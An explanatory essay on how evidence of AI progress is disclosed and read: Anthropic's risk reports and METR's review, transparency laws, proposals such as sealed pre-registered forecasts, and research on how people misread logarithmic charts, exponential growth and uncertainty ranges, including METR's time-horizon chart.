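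In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its progress by less than a factor of two. METR read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic also said in the private version that it was plausible the factor had already exceeded two, although it thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. The public statement was accurate, but a reader couldn't tell whether "less than two" meant 1.2 or 1.97. METR judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

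The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, set a threshold at the point where AI helps the company make as much progress in one year as it would otherwise make in two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

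On 10 November Anthropic told investors in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Counting expectations is reasonable because benchmark scores show a speed-up only after the research behind them is finished. But Zinner notes that the filing doesn't identify the future models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when. METR also couldn't publish some of the company's forecasts. Outsiders therefore know Anthropic's conclusion but have no forecast behind it that they could later check against results.

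McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks". When Zinner looked a week later, the newest entry on the company's policy page was still the August risk report. On 24 November, Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) still attributed the figures on Anthropic's progress to METR.

Anthropic's own account will help only if it includes enough detail to check. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report didn't adequately support the report's conclusion. Part of the report's case rested on an employee survey, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its sample size, wording and coarse questions. Redwood Research had complained in April, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, that almost nothing was public about the survey behind Anthropic's apparent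 claim of a fourfold productivity gain, or about what the company meant by that claim.

### What the law makes public

Anthropic has at least let an outsider look, but most companies have a poor record on disclosure. The latest Foundation Model Transparency Index, from 2025, scores 13 developers on 100 items of information. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The average fell from 58 to 40, perhaps partly because the researchers added companies and changed some of the items.

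Three laws require, or will require, some disclosure from developers of the largest models. The European Union's AI Act has a voluntary code of practice that explains how companies can comply. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

| Rules | What the public gets | What officials get |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | A summary of the training data and, where needed to manage serious risks, shortened safety documents | Full safety documents, and training compute on request |
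| SB 53 | A safety framework, a report with each new frontier model, and summaries of risk assessments | Reports of safety incidents, and summaries of the risks from models in internal use |
| RAISE Act | A safety framework | Reports of safety incidents within 72 hours |

None of these rules makes a company publish a model's training compute. The EU's summary of training data covers size, but only in broad ranges, and the top range for text starts at 10 trillion tokens. Meta had already trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, so a developer could use ten times as much text and still report the same range.

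SB 53 comes closest to covering unreleased models, because it requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from using these models internally. But those summaries are confidential, and companies may also remove trade secrets from what they publish if they describe what kind of information they removed and why. METR's report also leaves out confidential information about unreleased models.

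Lawmakers wrote these rules to manage dangerous models, so the rules do little to settle arguments about scaling. Reporting to officials does let a regulator see a company's secrets without revealing them to rivals. But the public then has to rely on the regulator's judgement, as it now relies on METR's.

### Proposals for more evidence

More companies could publish how often their agents complete real tasks, as OpenAI has done. Naam used such records to challenge the benchmark trends, and notes that Anthropic hasn't released comparably detailed data. Success rates reveal little about training methods, so publishing them would do little to help rivals. A bigger problem is that companies have an incentive not to publish. OpenAI's data gave critics numbers to use against it, while companies that published nothing avoided the comparison. Companies also choose which tasks to count and who judges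 them. To limit that freedom, a company could set aside a sample of tasks, run each new model on it, and have an outsider check a random selection of the results. The sample would still go out of date as researchers gave agents new kinds of work.

Outside evaluators could work inside the companies permanently. Anthropic has committed to this, and McCandlish says that METR's study, which is separate from that commitment, illustrates the benefit. The evaluators would see unreleased models and could correct public statements like the one in August. But a company can end the arrangement, or make it less useful, whenever it dislikes the findings. Evaluators who depend on access and might want jobs at the company also have reasons to soften their criticism.

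A legal right of access and narrower redaction rights would make evaluators more independent. Companies could keep their methods secret but would have to release totals and ranges, such as the growth rate of training compute. Mowshowitz supports a blunter remedy, a congressional subpoena for the full report. That would override the company's veto, but the report may leak from Congress, and the next company would be less willing to invite evaluators.

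A second measurement programme would reduce the dependence on METR without access to anyone's secrets. Suppose METR's methods put all its horizons off by a typical 30% in one direction, and each model's result has its own random error of 50%. Averaging n results from one programme leaves a typical error of

√(0.30² + 0.50²/n)

which is 31% for 52 results and still 30% for 104. If two independent programmes each produced 52 results, the error of their combined average would be 22%. Testing the same models would also show how much the two programmes disagree, which more results from METR can't reveal.

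A second programme would be expensive because it would need to time skilled people on long tasks, which METR itself can't do often enough. It might copy METR's tasks or harness to save money, but then it would share some of METR's errors. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already has some of the necessary methods. Costa cites its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which combined results on hidden tasks while holding the agents' software and token budgets fixed. But a government body has interests too, particularly when it tests a foreign competitor's model.

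Predictions registered before training would give the most direct evidence about scaling. Marin registers predictions for its open models, and OpenAI said in 2023 that it planned to do so. A commercial developer may reasonably object that if it announces a model's compute and expected performance, rivals will learn how large the model is and when to expect it. The company could avoid some of that harm by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of its forecast when training starts and the forecast itself when it releases the model. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the forecast document. If the document includes a long random string, nobody can work back to it from the code, but anyone can check that the two match once the document is public.

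A company could seal ten forecasts and reveal only the best one, so it would have to say in advance how many it had sealed and when it would open them, including those for models it never released. Each forecast also needs to cover both loss and useful tasks, and to name the compute and the test conditions, or the company could explain away a wrong forecast. Readers would lose little if publication were delayed by a year or two, since they could still score the forecast, and by then the information would be much less useful to a rival.

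## How non-specialists read forecasts and charts

Better evidence helps the public only if people draw the right conclusions from it. Researchers have rarely tested how people read evidence about AI, but they have tested how people read similar charts and numbers about other topics, especially during the COVID-19 pandemic, when newspapers regularly printed charts of exponential growth.

### Logarithmic and linear charts

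On a linear axis, equal distances represent equal amounts, so the step from 0 to 2,500 deaths is as tall as the step from 2,500 to 5,000. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal multiples, so the step from 10 to 100 is as tall as the step from 100 to 1,000.

Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020), in *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, showed 2,074 US adults a chart of the country's COVID-19 deaths up to 18 April 2020, randomly assigning each person a logarithmic or a linear axis. The researchers asked in which of two successive periods in early April deaths rose more, then repeated the question with data on an invented disease. They also asked for a forecast of total deaths a week later, counting it as accurate if it fell within the 95% range of a standard statistical forecast. The percentages below are calculated from their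 regression results.

| | Logarithmic chart | Linear chart |
|---|---|---|
| Correct about real deaths | 41% | 84% |
| Correct about the invented disease | 10% | 92% |
| Accurate forecast for the next week | 30% | 41% |

People who guessed would have done much better than 10%. Most people who saw the logarithmic chart apparently read height as an amount, so they took a flattening curve to mean fewer new deaths. Their forecasts were also too high on average. But most people forecast badly with either chart, so using a linear axis solves only part of the problem.

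Romano and colleagues also report that the axis changed how worried people were and which policies they wanted, but the evidence for this is weaker. In a plain comparison of the two groups, none of the answers about closing businesses, masks or taxes differed significantly. Differences appeared only after the researchers adjusted for other answers, including whether people had understood the chart. Because the axis affects understanding, that adjustment can create differences that the axis didn't cause. A Canadian experiment, *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support*, found that the axis had no effect on support for confinement.

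Logarithmic charts do have an advantage. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, an experiment with 122 volunteers, found that these charts helped people extend a steady exponential trend. Such a trend is a straight line on a logarithmic chart, so it is easy to continue. This is compatible with the other results, because the growth in US deaths was slowing in April 2020 and two of the three questions were about amounts. A logarithmic chart is better for judging whether the growth rate has changed, and a linear one is better for judging how much the last period added.

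### Underestimating exponential growth

People also misjudge exponential growth when no chart is involved. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* describes a tendency, documented since the 1970s, to treat such growth as if it added the same amount in each period. Even people with advanced training in mathematics do this.

In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, participants guessed the number of US coronavirus cases on each of the five days ending 21 March 2020. Their average guesses rose in nearly a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and understated the growth over the period by 45.7%.

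Suppose a model's time horizon has just doubled from six hours to 12 in four months. Someone who expects it to gain another six hours every four months will predict 30 hours a year from now, while continued doubling would give 96. If progress instead followed an S-curve that also rose from six hours to 12 but had a ceiling of 40, the horizon would reach about 34 hours, and the prediction of 30 would look good despite the mistake behind it. The bias may help to explain why the public in the LEAP survey expected models to reach an eight-hour 80% horizon nine years later than the superforecasters did, though the survey didn't test this.

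Knowing about the bias isn't enough to prevent it. In the experiment reported in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, 83% to 91% of participants, depending on the wording, expected other people to underestimate case numbers, but they still showed the bias themselves. Giving them doubling times instead of percentage growth rates reduced the error. *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures* describes another remedy, which is to lead people through the calculation one step at a time.

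These results support METR's practice of reporting doubling times. A news story could add the intermediate steps (24 hours after four months, 48 after eight, 96 after twelve) and state that these figures hold only if the trend continues.

### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Companies and journalists may leave out error ranges because they expect readers to trust a number less if it comes with one. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested whether readers do, in four online experiments with 4,249 people. Participants read a short text containing, for example, the number of unemployed people in the UK. Some saw only the number, some also saw a minimum and maximum, and others also saw a statement that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

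Across the four experiments, a numerical range lowered trust in the number very slightly, by 0.15 standard deviations, and had almost no effect on trust in the source. The verbal warning lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations. In one experiment, participants read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a very wide range of 17,000 to 215,000, and their trust was not significantly lower than without the range. Trust did fall when the researchers gave the range without the central figure.

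The researchers also ran a trial on the BBC News website with 1,531 readers of an article about unemployment. Readers who saw a range of 3.7% to 4.1% around the 3.9% rate considered the figure less certain than those who saw only the rate, but trusted it about as much. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues found similar results for COVID-19 statistics in an experiment with 10,519 people (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, 2023).

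But readers may notice a range without taking in its width. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range, people's sense of how uncertain the number was hardly changed. Writing "estimated" before a number had no measurable effect. Ranges drawn on a chart may be harder to understand than ranges in a sentence. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes small focus groups in which a confidence interval on a line graph confused women with less education and made them trust the information less.

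### Few experiments on AI itself

In the closest experiment to this subject, in March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told 2,440 US adults that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060, or gave them no date. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), which reprints the abstract, reports that earlier dates generally did not make people more concerned about losing jobs or more supportive of a universal basic income, retraining or limits on automation. Taken together, the three forecasts raised concern about unemployment but didn't change policy preferences.

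A longer account, UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), adds that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry. Its explanation, that people may have found that forecast more credible, is a guess. With only about 600 people in each group, a significant effect for one date and not for the others doesn't show that the dates had different effects. The article, a university's summary of its own experiment, could also leave readers with the wrong impression because it says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, which is hard to reconcile with its statement about 2060.

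Other experiments concern jobs. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024), in *The End of Work Feels Near*, gave randomly chosen people in the US and Germany scientific information about automation's likely effects on work. The information reduced their concerns, but how they responded depended on their prior beliefs. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment, with 11,418 people in three countries, to investigate why AI has not become a strongly polarising political issue.

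Nobody seems to have published an experiment that asks ordinary readers what they think a benchmark score or a time-horizon chart means. *More than Marketing?* (2024) comes closest for benchmarks, but it studied practitioners who choose AI models for particular uses. They could rule out a model because of a low score, but they didn't necessarily use one with a high score. Most newspaper readers can't test a model themselves after seeing its score, so they may put more weight on the score.

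### What readers take from METR's chart

The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) calls METR's time-horizon chart "a Rorschach test for AI". Optimists have cited it as evidence that AGI is close, and people worried about safety as evidence that catastrophe is approaching, though the chart measures neither. Thompson quotes Sydney Von Arx of METR, who also thinks people are "reading too much into the graph".

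The chart usually has a logarithmic axis, on which a rise from four minutes to one hour is as tall as a rise from one hour to 15 hours. If people read it as they read the COVID-19 charts, many will think the later gain was no larger in hours than the earlier one. Others may assume that the straight line must continue. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) notes that METR's original trend line had an R² of 0.98, meaning that it accounted for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizons, but this figure measures only how well the line fits past models.

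A linear axis has the opposite fault, since it could make steady doubling look like a sudden jump. Every model before 2024 would lie almost flat along the bottom, and the latest ones would rise steeply. Showing both versions side by side would help readers notice that the shape depends on the axis.

The axis also affects how large the uncertainty looks. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. It covers about 14% of the height of a logarithmic chart from two seconds to 16 hours, but 58% of a linear chart that ends at 16 hours. Thomas Kwa, who helped create the measure, wrote for METR that he had no idea whether the model's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. He also thinks it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. People pay little attention to the width of a range, so a sentence saying this beside the chart might be more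 useful than the error bar alone.

The 50% success rate is also easy to misread. Someone who hears that a model has a five-hour horizon may assume that it nearly always completes shorter tasks. But on METR's first curve for Opus 4.5, halving the task length from the 50% horizon raises the success rate only to 60%. The curve also gives the expected number of successes at other lengths:

| Time a skilled person needs | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 4 hours | 16 hours |
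|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes in 100 attempts | 85 | 71 | 53 | 33 |

A table like this shows that the model often fails at short tasks and sometimes succeeds at very long ones. It also needs a label saying that these are software tasks. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus complained that social media posts had applied METR's result to tasks in general. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for work that requires reading a computer screen.

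Fithian and his co-author, Drew Nguyen, suggest a similar display for the whole trend, with one line for each task length showing how the chance of success has risen from model to model. It would show that going from a four-minute horizon to a 15-minute one was a small step, which METR's chart hides. They acknowledge that exponential growth is harder to see in their version and that its scale isn't intuitive.

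The makers of other AI tests have given more thought to presentation. *AILuminate* (2025), which describes a safety benchmark, lists readers' misunderstanding of its graphics as a risk and proposes testing the design on its intended users and revising it. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) summarises each model's results in a plain-language "AI Nutrition Label", with the detailed metrics available separately. Researchers could test whether readers understand such a label better than a chart. METR could randomly show visitors to its website different versions of its chart and ask them a few questions, as the BBC trial did.

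### A comparison with climate projections

Fithian notes that one writer compared METR's chart to the Keeling Curve, the record of rising atmospheric carbon dioxide. The Keeling Curve shows direct measurements, whereas the time horizons on METR's chart are statistical estimates. Climate science is still a useful example for AI, because researchers have graded its old forecasts.

*Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) examined 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007. According to NASA, the researchers compared these projections with observed temperatures up to the end of 2017. A projection can fail because its physics is wrong or because its makers misjudged future greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers therefore graded each projection on both warming over time and warming per unit of forcing.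 Forcing is the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences.

Suppose a climate model predicted 1°C of warming, assuming that forcing would rise by 2 watts per square metre. If forcing rose by only 1.6 watts per square metre and the Earth warmed by 0.8°C, the forecast was too high by a quarter. But warming was 0.5°C for each watt per square metre in both the model and the real climate, so the error came from the assumed emissions rather than the physics.

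*Fifty-Year Performance of Climate Models* (2020) reports that, on the first test, ten of the 17 projections did not differ significantly from observations. After allowing for errors in forcing, Hausfather and colleagues found that 14 were consistent with observations. RealClimate (2019) concludes that the models were right "for mostly the right reasons", but accepts that there is still real uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds.

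AI forecasters could separate their assumptions in the same way. Suppose a forecaster predicts that compute will grow tenfold in two years and that each tenfold increase will make time horizons four times as long. Compute then grows only fourfold, but horizons still become four times as long. The forecaster was right about horizons but wrong about both compute and its effect. If horizons follow a power law in compute, a tenfold increase would have made them ten times as long rather than four. A grader who looked only at the horizon forecast would trust this person's next forecast too much.

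According to METR, one of the most important results of its original time-horizon paper was an extrapolation to a horizon of one working month (167 hours) in 2030. The forecast extends the trend without a separate assumption about compute. In 2030 we'll be able to say whether the date was right, but if it was wrong, we won't be able to tell from that alone whether compute grew more slowly or improved ability less than expected. Even if a forecast stated assumptions about both, checking them would require figures for the compute developers had really used, which they often withhold.

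Other parts of the climate method don't apply to AI forecasts. Physics explains why extra greenhouse gas warms the planet and gives scientists reason to expect roughly the same response outside the range they have observed. Researchers have no comparable theory of how much ability a model should gain from more compute. Better training methods also keep changing that gain, so a grader would need the forecaster to state a third assumption, about training methods.

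Climate researchers could compare a projection from 1970 with a measurement from 2017 because a degree meant the same thing in both years. The meaning of a time horizon can change because it depends on which tasks METR chooses. Developers can also train models to do well on a test, a problem that temperature measurements don't have. If an AI forecast is to be graded in 2030, somebody therefore has to keep a fixed version of the test working until then.
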